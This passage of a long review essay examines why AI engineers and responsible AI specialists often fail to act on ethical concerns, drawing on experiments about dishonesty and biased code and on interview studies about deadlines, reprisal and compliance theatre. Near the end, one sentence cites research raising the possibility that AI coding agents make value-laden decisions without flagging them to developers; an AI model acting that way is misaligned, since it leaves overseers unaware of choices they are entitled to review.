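Both groups were offered the same money, so the experiment tested professional culture rather than pay. It suggested that people who are honest at home can be less honest when they think of themselves as employees. Five years later, however, Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo used the same method with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. In *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (2019), they reported no significant increase in dishonesty when bankers thought about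 their jobs.

The original result may have been a fluke, or true of one bank but not of others. Either way, it would be a mistake to assume that reminding AI engineers of their employer makes them less honest. If culture matters as much as the first study suggested, it probably varies between AI companies too, and an experiment at one company would not be conclusive for the others.

A company can also end up with staff who object little to its work without changing anyone's values. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber examined this in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), using laboratory experiments, surveys and administrative wage data. In the laboratory, work that people considered immoral paid more than other work, and the people who minded it least were more likely to do it. Outside the laboratory, those people were also more inclined to work in industries with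 a bad moral reputation. The wage data showed higher pay in such industries, although this evidence is only correlational.

In a hypothetical example of this sorting, five equally skilled engineers would each build an ordinary product for $150,000 a year. To build one that many people consider harmful, one would want no extra pay, and the others would want an extra $10,000, $20,000, $50,000 and $100,000. A company that needs three of them and pays everyone the same has to offer $170,000, and it hires the three with the weakest objections. A researcher who then interviewed the team would find little concern about harm and might conclude that the job had reduced it, when in fact the two engineers with the strongest objections had never joined.

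Sorting is a different process from crowding out. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to measure the same people's views before they joined the organisation and again some years later. Changing the bonus scheme might free an engineer to act on her concerns, but it would do much less if sorting had produced a team with few concerns to begin with.

Since 2021, journals have retracted several well-known studies of dishonesty after other researchers found signs of fabricated data. The studies of word puzzles, day-care fines and bankers are not among them, but the retractions are a reason to put less trust in any single striking result about cheating, particularly if it comes from a small sample and nobody else has reproduced it.

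### Experiments with programmers

Engineers must notice a flaw before incentives can lead them to hide it. Ferman and Finamor (2025) studied how people detect coding errors, using applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The selection process included a coding task in which a particular simple error was easy to make. The researchers designed the task so that the error gave some applicants an expected result and others a surprising one. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch the error when the result surprised them.

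These applicants wanted the job, so they had a strong reason to be careful. An engineer who expects men to rank higher for a warehouse role may likewise accept a ranking that puts them at the top, but check the code if the ranking is reversed. Ferman and Finamor varied the result rather than the reward for finishing, so it remains unknown whether a launch bonus would make engineers check expected results even less.

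People may also judge a tool more kindly because they made it. USC Marshall's *Research shows effect of inventor bias on technology algorithms and AI* reports that Maya Cratsley and Nathanael Fast found initial evidence of this in two experiments. They called it the "Inventor's Bias Effect", a tendency for inventors to be too optimistic about what their products do well and how people will use them. If the effect holds among professional engineers, the person best placed to find a flaw in the hiring tool is inclined to think well of it, even without a bonus.

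The largest of these experiments used a task much like the invented one. In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 machine-learning engineers wrote algorithms to predict people's maths performance from the kind of information found on a job application. Most were taking a university course in machine learning and did the task as graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers with almost four years of experience on average. Each engineer's algorithm made predictions for 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers had. The researchers also fed in pairs of applicants identical except for gender, to see whether the predictions differed.

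Chance determined what each engineer had to work with:

- A comparison group received training data that under-represented some kinds of people, in the way that real data often does.
- Another group received representative data.
- A third received the flawed data with a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- A fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting the problem.

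Biased predictions came mainly from the training data. Engineers with representative data produced less biased algorithms, and about one-third of that improvement came from their own behaviour, as they spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to rewards. Cowgill and colleagues reasoned that an extra hour of work achieves more with good data, so engineers have more reason to put it in. In a company, a bonus for accuracy would therefore do least for the teams with the worst data, which are the most likely to build an unfair tool.

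The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by reducing variance (the inconsistency of their errors) rather than bias (their average error). Suppose an algorithm scores one woman 20 points too high and another 40 points too low, so that it underrates them by 10 points on average. After a reminder, a more careful engineer might produce an algorithm that underrates both women by 10 points. Its errors are smaller and more consistent, but it disadvantages women by the same amount on average.

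Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and overall the engineers given the guide wrote worse algorithms than those given only the reminder. This result is discouraging for a company that hopes to solve the problem by circulating a document, although a course or a colleague's help might work better than a guide read alone before a deadline.

Cowgill and colleagues also gave the engineers an implicit-association test, which measures how strongly people link gender with careers. Engineers with low bias scores did not write less biased code, and neither did women or members of minority groups. However, men's algorithms tended to make similar errors to one another, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men. The test measures automatic associations, not how much someone cares about fairness,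 so these results don't show whether an engineer with strong ethical values would have built a fairer tool.

The rewards in this experiment never conflicted with ethics. In the design that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had registered in advance, also under the title *Biased Programmers?*, freelancers were offered prizes and bonuses for accurate predictions. Students were graded on accuracy, and the researchers randomly varied both the accuracy required to pass and the extra credit for doing better. They tested every algorithm on the same representative population, including the people whom the flawed data had left out. An engineer who corrected the bias would therefore tend to score higher, earn more and treat women more fairly.

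The engineer working on the hiring tool has different incentives, because a three-week correction would make her team miss its launch date. In the multitask model, engineers put less effort into checking for harm because nobody measures it. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua in effect made part of the checking measurable by scoring accuracy on a representative population. A company could similarly judge the hiring tool on a representative group of applicants, including mothers with gaps in their work history. But it would need to know how well those applicants would have done in the job, and employers rarely learn that about people they reject.

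*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment that examined ethical choices more directly, though only hypothetical ones. In 11 scenarios, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and were told that it was the backbone of the company's culture. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

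Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test. The response counts imply that 43% of the professionals who saw the code were willing to write such software, compared with 38% of those who did not. These people had just read that their employer took ethics seriously, and nobody was offering them a bonus or threatening their jobs.

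The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In a scenario about the responsibility to report a problem, 18% of professionals who saw the code chose one of the two possible actions, compared with 34% of those who did not, and even this gap was not statistically significant. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the result is stronger evidence that a detailed code adds little to a general statement about ethics than that both are ineffective.

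In the study by McNamara and colleagues, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories, and none of them was willing to write the cheating software. Knowing about a past scandal may make an ethical problem easier to recognise, as ethical fading would predict. But the students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow such news may care more about ethics anyway.

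Neither of these experiments tested a reward for ethical work. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, planned an experiment that would, but the paper presents only the theory and the design. They intended to give AI developers a scenario and vary whether it included rewards or sanctions. They expected that rewards would strengthen developers' own motivation to explain and document their decisions, as long as the rewards didn't feel like pressure, and that sanctions would weaken it. One reward they considered was a bounty for finding bias, modelled on companies' payments to people who report security flaws.

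That prediction is plausible, but a bounty could also crowd out an engineer's own motive for testing. A scenario would be a weak test of this, because people do not always accurately predict how money will change their motives.

### What a decisive experiment would require

A better experiment would use real product teams and put a financial incentive in conflict with their ethical values. A large company could randomly select some teams to keep their usual bonus for launching on time. The other teams would receive the same bonus even if they launched late, provided they had delayed to fix a documented harm. Researchers would plant a flaw in each product, such as a penalty for gaps in work history, and record whether the team found, reported and fixed it before launch.

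The number of teams needed would be a serious obstacle. Suppose 40% of teams fix the flaw under the usual bonus and 60% do so when a delay costs them nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 95 teams in each group. Counting individual engineers instead would not solve the problem, because people on the same team share a manager and a deadline and influence each other's opinions. Few companies have 190 comparable teams working on products in which the same kind of flaw could occur.

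The researchers would also need to know what the engineers were thinking when they made the decision. Asking an engineer whether the tool is fair could remind her of an ethical question she had stopped considering, which could change the result. It would be safer to ask engineers, on the day of the decision, to list the considerations that mattered to them, and to ask directly about fairness only in a few randomly chosen teams.

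After six months, the company could return the teams whose bonuses had been protected to the usual scheme, and later restore the protection. How quickly and fully those teams then resumed checking would help to distinguish the multitask model from motivation crowding. Staff turnover would blur the comparison, since some of the engineers who cared most might have left by then.

A company would have legal and practical reasons to refuse such an experiment. If it showed that launch bonuses lead staff to release discriminatory products, rejected applicants could use the finding in court. The company would also have to pay similar teams on different terms, deceive its engineers about the planted flaw, and make sure the flaw never reached a real applicant. Telling the engineers about the study beforehand would spoil it, because people who expect a hidden flaw will look for one. By one count, only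 two of 161 industry studies included controlled experiments of any kind.

Researchers could partly test this without a company's permission. They could hire freelance engineers, as Cowgill and colleagues did, and give them a dataset with a hidden bias against mothers. A randomly chosen half would be offered a large bonus for delivering by Friday, although fixing the bias would take until Monday. This would create the conflict missing from the existing experiments at modest cost, and the tool would never need to rank anyone. But a freelancer who loses a bonus can find another client the following week, while an employee may risk a promotion, unvested shares or a visa.

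## Interviews with engineers and developers

Engineers have told interviewers about facing risks such as losing a visa or unvested shares, which no experiment has imposed. In 2026 Alessia Vlasceanu and Caroline Jay reported on in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain. Many also described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to add.

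Vlasceanu and Jay call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". They attribute it to deadlines, commercial pressure, rewards that favour speed over rigour, and box-ticking compliance procedures. The result is what they call "compliance theatre", where a company signals a commitment to ethics that it does not consistently practise. Sociologists would recognise this as decoupling. Vlasceanu thinks that training individual engineers harder "is not going to make the difference", because they already know and care about the risks.

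The university's announcement does not include the number of engineers or any quotes from them, so it is hard to judge how many had these experiences. The researchers plan to test their findings with a larger survey.

### Whether engineers know the right thing to do

For *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (2024), Griffin, Green and Welie interviewed 40 AI developers from around the world in 2022, recruiting them through LinkedIn. They concluded that developers have the will and the freedom to act on their ethical views, but lack skill in working through ethical problems.

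Twenty-seven of the 40 said that at some point in the previous five years they had been unsure what the ethical thing to do was. One worked at a technology company that, in line with earlier guidance, did not collect data on its users' race. Newer guidance called for products that work equally well for every race. More authority would not have resolved the developer's uncertainty, because the only way to check whether the product met the newer guidance was to infer users' race from other data, which raises its own ethical problems.

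Only four of the 40 interviewees described knowing the right thing to do but being unable to do it. Seventeen developers said they could pause a project or withdraw part of a product to investigate a possible harm. Another 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they had no such authority. Seven developers also cited cases in which colleagues in their field had stopped a project for ethical reasons.

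The two studies probably disagree partly because of the questions they asked. Griffin and colleagues asked developers about times when they had been unsure. A developer who had known what to do but was overruled by a manager could truthfully have said there were none, so the four who mentioned such conflicts are likely an undercount. Engineers who have the authority to pause a project can also be penalised for using it. The engineer with the hiring tool might have every right to hold back her own code and still expect a worse performance review if she did.

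Both problems seem real and call for different remedies. Expert advice could have helped the developer who didn't know whether to infer users' race, but it would do little for an engineer who already knows which safeguard to build. Developers who wanted help mostly turned to trusted colleagues, and nine said there was nowhere to go for help. None mentioned a code of ethics, which is consistent with the experiment where reading one made no significant difference to software developers' answers.

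### What engineers did about their concerns

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them in the summer of 2022. They recruited people through Twitter, programming forums, a blog and a developers' meetup, and asked them whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on. The study covered software in general, although most interviewees built "smart" machines of some kind. Only one of the 21 worked for a Big Tech company at the time.

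The most common concerns were military uses (17 respondents), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Only three people raised inequality, the concern closest to the hiring tool.

The outcome of a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it threatened. One engineer found a possible safety error in a simulation of construction cranes. Several cranes had recently been in serious accidents, so his company investigated eagerly and traced the problem to a data-entry mistake. By contrast, an interviewee at a payday lender objected to the business itself and saw no point in saying so. He thought the founders would hear "either you shut down or I'm leaving" and let him leave.

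One engineer was told to build an app that tracked employees' locations, often on their personal phones. He suggested turning off tracking whenever they left the work site. His manager agreed that privacy was a problem but rejected the fix because it was "too much work".

The other engineer was working on software that rounded map coordinates, which could wrongly deny some homeowners flood insurance. He had lost belongings in a flood himself. He proposed that the software flag properties near the boundary for a further check. The client said she didn't care, and he quit after his own manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work.

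Others got their way by making a business argument. A machine-learning researcher feared that software for identifying people from their faces would be used for surveillance. He raised this with his managers but argued mainly that the team was too understaffed to build it. The project switched to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. An engineer working on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients. He refused to do it and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered the update.

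Some engineers resisted without telling anyone. One deliberately did a poor job on a system for getting around spam filters. Others refused work or resigned, with mixed results. When one contractor turned down a job, the company hired someone else, and the contractor wondered whether it would have been better to take the contract and do it badly. But another heard that the client had cancelled the project after he resigned. An engineer's power to stop a product may depend heavily on how hard they are to replace.

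### Deadlines and rewards

Griffin and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who was fairly sure what a product needed, but whose company had already made commitments to its customers. The team's aim became to "make this look good on paper and still release it on time". Another data scientist said that once a team had confirmed its product was legal, "there is no time to think of ethics".

Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues (2022) held three online workshops in 2021 for *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'*. The 19 participants worked with AI in fields such as cybersecurity, media and healthcare. Most disliked the industry's preference for speed because it led to faulty products that could harm users. One thought junior developers were in the worst position, since they face "pressure from the business to do things fast in a bad way" while their employers expect them to stay out of ethical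 arguments.

For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners about bias in AI. They described having to justify work on fairness in organisations driven by deadlines, budgets and performance figures. Vague policies and rapid development gradually weakened their intention to design responsibly.

Some of this pressure comes from the technical work rather than from managers. A developer told Griffin and colleagues that it is difficult to apply ethics after struggling for six hours to get a software package running, and a roboticist said that getting anything to work takes up most of a developer's "headspace". In the multitask model, technical work and ethics compete for the same hours, and they would still compete if the company abolished its launch bonuses.

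The interviews contain much less about promotion and other rewards. A robotics researcher worried that people in the researcher's own community would eventually lose their jobs to robots, but didn't look for help because "the incentive is what are you inventing and how many publications you have". In line with Jackall's view, an engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues thought it might be possible to change a company by rising to its leadership, but only if you "compromise your ideals quite heavily" on the way up.

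Hardly any of the published quotations come from people who admit they kept quiet to get ahead. Ambition may matter less than the fear of losing a job, but it is also much more embarrassing to confess to a stranger.

### Fear of reprisal

The people Widder and colleagues interviewed often gave money as the reason it was hard to act on ethical concerns, mentioning families, high prices and reliance on the job. People with savings, little debt or nobody else to support found it easier. Seniority also helped. One respondent moved off a troubling project without much difficulty, partly because he was senior and had plenty of other projects to choose from.

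The risk was greater for immigrants. An interviewee explained that Indian engineers on H-1B visas who lose their jobs have so little time to find another that "you end up taking whatever is available". He said he would never leave a job without another lined up.

Another interviewee found it easier to act after receiving life insurance money when their father died. The case somewhat resembles an experiment, because the payment was unrelated to the person's ethics or the employer's conduct. But bereavement can also change what someone cares about, and the account is only one person's recollection.

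Engineers also feared for their reputations. "If you break those rules you're blacklisted", one developer told Griffin and colleagues. The data scientist whose team wanted to look good on paper expected a lawsuit for speaking to a journalist, and ridicule or dismissal for going to senior managers. None of these people had tested their predictions, but some reprisals did happen. In the study by Widder and colleagues, a worker in the aid sector raised a concern and was told by a director that their career there was more or less over.

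Fear of being punished for objecting can keep an engineer silent even if the fear is mistaken, but what a company can do about it depends on whether it is. A speech about openness will not help if managers do punish objections, but if they don't, a few well-known examples of people who objected and were later promoted might.

### Narrow jobs and team norms

Modern AI products combine many ready-made components, and engineers often work on only one of them. Widder and Nafus, in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects about how this affects their sense of responsibility. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises their finding as engineers accepting responsibility for the components they control and possibly ignoring harms elsewhere. On the hiring team, the engineer who supplies the work-history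 feature could test it thoroughly without ever asking how the ranking uses it.

Some people choose to define their job narrowly. Griffin and colleagues reported that one data scientist preferred "learning and trying to implement AI, not thinking about ethics". In other cases, the company sets the limits. An engineer working on virtual-reality software suggested letting users choose a skin colour and adding controls for people with one hand, but was told that "nobody asked for it".

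Ali, Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring How AI Engineers Perceive and Develop Translational Ethical Competency*, have so far interviewed 12 engineers who design AI systems. Their preliminary finding is that engineers interpret ethical questions in terms of their organisation's policies. This could help an engineer whose concern is covered by a policy. For example, one respondent to the 2022 survey worked at a company where nobody had to work on military software, so refusing that work did not take courage. But a concern that no policy mentions may look like a private opinion.

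In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with 16 people in three company teams and one group of activists. Each group played a card game that pairs a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user, and asks what could go wrong. Nearly all the players then compared the game with ethics discussions in their usual work. Power differences within the group and ideas about what was in "scope" affected what people felt able to criticise. The game widened the conversation, but Widder and colleagues doubted that it would change any products, since people risk nothing by criticising an imaginary one.

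A pleasant workplace can discourage objections, as a hostile one does. When asked what had made it harder to raise a concern, one survey respondent wrote, "The boss was a friendly chap". The researcher who steered his team away from identifying faces said working remotely had helped, because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

Workplace norms can also persist even when an employee repeatedly objects to them. A workshop participant in the study by Ryan and colleagues spent about six months trying to persuade an employer to stop relying on flawed research. The practice was "too embedded in their culture" to change, and the participant left.

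### Passing responsibility on

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia, divided equally between companies, the public sector and universities. They accepted some ethical responsibility themselves and assigned the rest to the powerful bodies that set the terms of their work, the people who use the products, and AI systems that develop in ways their makers cannot control.

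According to Ryan and colleagues' summary, many interviewees first asked whether something was legal, and some regarded ethics as a "nice to have". They could not describe their employers' ethics guidelines but were adamant that these employers upheld ethical values. This looks very much like the assumption of good faith that Meyer and Rowan thought allowed decoupled organisations to keep operating. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) similarly reports that developers left the main responsibility to users, even when they acted responsibly in other ways.

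A developer in the study by Griffin and colleagues worked on a model that decided how much credit a bank should give people with no borrowing history. The data showed that it gave much less credit to women than to men. The developer told a manager, who replied, "it is what it is". Staff were not supposed to say what the model was doing. If anyone asked, the developer explained, "You just say, 'It's the algorithm.'"

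Engineers sometimes have good reason to pass on responsibility. They cannot foresee every use of a product, and legislators are better placed than a software team to decide how much risk the public should bear. One workshop participant argued that protecting vulnerable users was too vague a duty to give to technology companies at all. But whoever supposedly holds the responsibility must know about the problem and be able to act on it, which was not true of the women applying for credit or of the algorithm.

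### Who takes part and what they leave out

People who agree to an interview about ethics have probably thought about it more than their colleagues have, and this can greatly distort the results. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 engineers have had a serious ethical conflict at work. If half of them volunteer for a study, but only 2% of the other 900 do, the study will have 50 people with a conflict and 18 without. Almost three-quarters of its participants will report a serious conflict, although only a tenth of the engineers have had one.

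Widder and colleagues sought people with concerns, and say that their results cannot show how common any concern is. Ryan and colleagues recruited interviewees through project members' personal contacts. Companies also influence who takes part, since many of the teams that Widder and colleagues approached for the card-game study were reluctant to give them access. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) focuses instead on "non-champions" of responsible AI, the people whom a call for volunteers is most likely to miss.

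Self-selection among interviewees affects some conclusions more than others. If many people who are willing to discuss ethics for 45 minutes are unsure what is right, their less interested colleagues are unlikely to be much surer. But volunteers' reports that they cared about ethics and were overruled cannot support the claim that the same is true of engineers in general.

The second problem is that "my employer wouldn't let me" is a flattering explanation. It may be true, but Bandura would also expect to hear it from someone who had gone along with a harmful project and wanted to feel better about it. The most believable accounts come from people who suffered for objecting, such as the engineer who resigned over flood insurance, or who admit to something unflattering, such as doing bad work on purpose. Even then, the interviewer usually hears only one side. The manager who rejected the location-tracking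 fix may have had a good reason, or may remember the conversation differently. Interviews with the managers, and emails and design documents from the time, would help settle such questions.

An engineer can also act sincerely on values that outsiders reject. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) finds that AI developers' values and ideological orientations diverge significantly from the public's. When a team releases something the public finds objectionable, all its members may have acted in line with their own values.

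People whose ethical concern has faded are the hardest to study, because they have nothing to report. Ten of the 40 developers in the LinkedIn sample said they had not been unsure about what was ethical in the previous five years. Each may have faced only easy cases, known the answer or failed to notice an ethical question, and the reply would sound the same in every case. These interviews give some sign that developers missed such questions, since Griffin and colleagues found that they very often saw their choices as purely technical. One developer recalled that early papers on bias were eye-opening, because before then "we were all just running data experiments". That sounds more like inexperience than faded concern, since the question had apparently not occurred to them yet.

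Ali and colleagues ask engineers to reconstruct particular design decisions, which may bring out choices that the engineers never thought of as involving ethics. However, the interviewers first introduce a list of ethical principles and a case about self-driving cars. Engineers who have just discussed justice and autonomy may see an old decision differently and forget how they saw it at the time.

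Most of these interviews are also several years old. In 2022 an engineer told Widder and colleagues that every software developer he knew had found new work within a week or two, even during the 2008 financial crisis. Engineers who are less confident of finding another job have more reason to stay quiet. The work has also changed, because AI coding agents now write software that engineers once wrote. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) raises the possibility that these agents make value-laden decisions without flagging them, and proposes research on whether developers who use them notice fewer ethical problems.

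### Which theories the interviews support

The interviews rule out ethical fading as a complete explanation. The engineer who worked on flood insurance knew who would suffer and why, and he recalled being so distressed by an assignment that he threw up in the car park before work. But the interviews provide little evidence of how common fading is. Even if it accounted for nine out of ten harmful releases, interviews with volunteers would look much the same, because engineers who hadn't noticed an ethical problem would have no conflict to describe.

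The accounts of deadlines fit the multitask model well, since engineers knew which work they were neglecting, but these accounts cannot show that the work would resume if the deadline moved. Decoupling also has good support, though the gap between policy and practice can evidently last whether or not engineers see it. Engineers who describe compliance theatre can see that practice falls short of policy, while the Australian practitioners trusted policies they could not describe.

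Lack of power and moral disengagement are hard to separate. One interviewee told Widder and colleagues that someone with dependents or a medical condition gives ethics less weight and can talk themselves into believing that "I don't really have a choice". For such a person, the financial risk is both a real constraint and an excuse. An employer who reduced the risk would remove both, so better conduct afterwards would not show which had mattered more.

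Evidence for motivation crowding is weak, because none of these researchers tracked an engineer's motives before and after a change in pay. One engineer did become less committed over time, but because a client and a manager had both dismissed his concerns rather than because of pay. He grew cynical and tried not to get too involved in later jobs, so that he could leave more easily if someone asked him to do something unethical.

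Engineers' ethical concerns may appear to fade partly because people with such concerns avoid certain jobs. Several respondents in the 2022 survey had turned down offers or dropped out of hiring processes for ethical reasons, and one interviewee thought he might have to move to another state to avoid defence work. The teams they would have joined may therefore have fewer people with an ethical conflict to report.

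## Interviews with ethics and responsible AI specialists

Companies pay responsible AI specialists to find and raise ethical problems, so these specialists cannot say that ethics was somebody else's job, as an engineer who lets a flaw pass can. The lack of a mandate therefore cannot by itself explain why a team releases a product despite a specialist's warning. The specialist may have lacked authority or good evidence, or the warning may have threatened other people's goals.

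### From volunteers to paid roles

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at established technology companies with large offices in California and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. They called these people "ethics owners", because in corporate language the owner of a project oversees it across the organisation. Nearly all said their roles existed largely because of outside pressure, which had grown after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in political campaigns.

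The ethics owners worked among colleagues who believed that talented engineers could judge the ethics of their own products, that technology could solve social problems and that the market would reward the best solutions. Metcalf and colleagues argued that these beliefs limited what the owners could attempt. Ethics tended to become a checklist or piece of software that a team could finish, and nobody wanted a safeguard that would make the company less competitive. One executive feared that a company following rules that "don't even exist" would put itself at a disadvantage.

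*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang et al., 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people who worked on responsible AI projects at 19 organisations. Only 15 had official responsible AI roles. The other 11 volunteered their time, so they lacked a mandate, and some struggled to fit the work into their performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed.

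Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, particularly from the press. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the American investigative news organisation. Another took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues.

Responsible AI (RAI) work now relies less on volunteers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes many practitioners as having RAI among their formal duties. But an official role did not solve every problem in 2019, when most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed found it hard to show what their work had achieved because companies measured clicks, new users and revenue rather than harms prevented.

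### Responsibility without authority

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. They called these specialists "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have little formal power and must change their organisations by persuasion. The researchers invited more than 150 people to take part, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

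The specialists generally found product teams friendly. One who had worked at a large technology company said nobody was hostile, but teams would reply, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product managers resisted most when a recommendation threatened the launch date.

Companies also judged teams by a few headline measures, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement by default.

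The same intern had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations especially harm specialists who rely on personal relationships, because a sympathetic manager may move to another team just as the specialist needs help. A formal right to approve releases would be less vulnerable to reorganisations.

Specialists could also suffer personally for doing their job. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company left because he expected to discover a serious problem around the time of a launch and have to tell a team to "pull the plug". He realised there were "really no protections in place for me". Ali and colleagues found that the risk was often greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, some of whom also felt the strongest duty to speak up.

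Hiring a specialist can make diffusion of responsibility worse. Some product teams saw ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all the work to the specialist, although they understood the model better. Other teams had no contact with specialists. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

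Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are far too few to estimate how many product managers know of such teams, but some specialists may never reach the person who makes decisions about a product.

By 2023 some companies had more formal procedures. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Half of the interviewees worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell to other businesses. The most developed programmes had several checkpoints before a release, with named people responsible for approval.

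These procedures did not always give specialists much influence. An applied scientist whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures was brought in three months before a major launch. The team was told "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think", and then to do its best. Ahlawat and colleagues found that specialists had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a launch, but fixing it can delay the launch or remove a feature the product team wants to sell.

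Many of the specialists accepted this arrangement. The same scientist was frustrated when teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but thought product managers should make the final decision because a model also has to be useful and affordable. A team that overrules a specialist may therefore have made a reasonable trade-off, but the person who makes it usually has a personal stake in the launch.

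### How a specialist gets a change made

A specialist who lacks the authority to stop a project needs someone on the product team to agree to a change. Ahlawat and colleagues give the most detailed account of how this happens, and the invented hiring tool can illustrate the steps.

Specialists begin by finding out what teams are building and looking for a sympathetic product manager. Many of those interviewed spent a lot of time on these relationships because no rule required product teams to tell them anything. The managers who involved them often had a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare. Ideally, specialists get involved while the product is still being designed, because one who first hears about a hiring tool nine days before its release has far fewer options, even with a sympathetic product manager.

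The next step is to connect the problem to something the product manager already has to care about. One specialist told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product". For the hiring tool, the specialist could say that the ranking hides qualified candidates customers are paying to find.

Legal risk is an even stronger argument. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said that one lawyer can override any amount of executive disagreement by calling something a regulatory requirement. The specialist could therefore ask the company's lawyers whether rejected mothers might bring a discrimination claim.

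Finally, the specialist has to fit the fix to the release schedule. Some interviewees negotiated which changes a product needed before launch and which could wait for later versions. The hiring team could switch off the work-history feature, release the tool on 24 September as planned and put a retrained model into the next version. The product manager would still meet the quarterly goal, and the tool would stop marking applicants down directly for gaps in their work history.

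Negotiations can also end with only part of the problem solved. On one generative AI product, specialists wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team saw allowing them as a selling point. It continued to allow them but accepted the specialists' more cautious advice on other parts of the system.

A promise to fix the rest later may not be reliable either. Product teams often preferred a quick repair that left the underlying model or data unchanged. The applied scientist thought these teams would choose one "9 times out of 10" if responsible AI staff weren't involved. One company hurriedly added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems.

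Specialists had more power during a crisis, such as a scandal or a period of public unrest, when companies worried more about their reputations. One engineer had built a way to distinguish kinds of sensitive content for such periods and was able to turn it into a longer-term project. Specialists can prepare for a crisis, but one may not happen before a particular launch.

### What the recasting leaves out

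Presenting an ethical concern as a business problem works only when the two overlap. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if it carried no legal risk in the near or medium term and fixing it would badly hurt the product's results.

Arguments about product quality also favour large groups of users. Suppose 10,000 people apply through the hiring tool, 500 of them have a gap in their work history, and the tool wrongly marks down 200 of those 500. Correcting all 200 mistakes would reduce the error rate among people with gaps by 40 percentage points, but the overall error rate by only two. A product manager who looks only at the overall rate could reasonably decide that another improvement matters more.

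The people a product harms may not be its customers. An employer who buys a hiring tool wants enough good candidates, and may be satisfied with a ranking that overlooks many mothers. Legal arguments have a similar weakness, because they protect people only against harms the law recognises. One specialist's team worked on making AI systems easier to explain until the company moved it to legal compliance. The specialist felt the team now did the right thing for the business and "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

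If Tenbrunsel and Messick are right about euphemisms, avoiding the word "fairness" could also encourage ethical fading. If the specialist calls the flaw in the hiring tool a quality problem, the team may fix it without learning to recognise similar flaws. But a team that won't listen to ethical arguments might not learn anything from them either. None of these interview studies tested which effect is stronger.

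Specialists also have career incentives. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off before or after their interview, and one said that the work of ethics teams could be "wiped out overnight". Helping a product team meet its goals is a good way to show that an ethics team is worth keeping. Some specialists therefore narrowed their requests in advance when they expected a refusal. A count of rejected recommendations would miss the concerns that specialists had decided not to raise.

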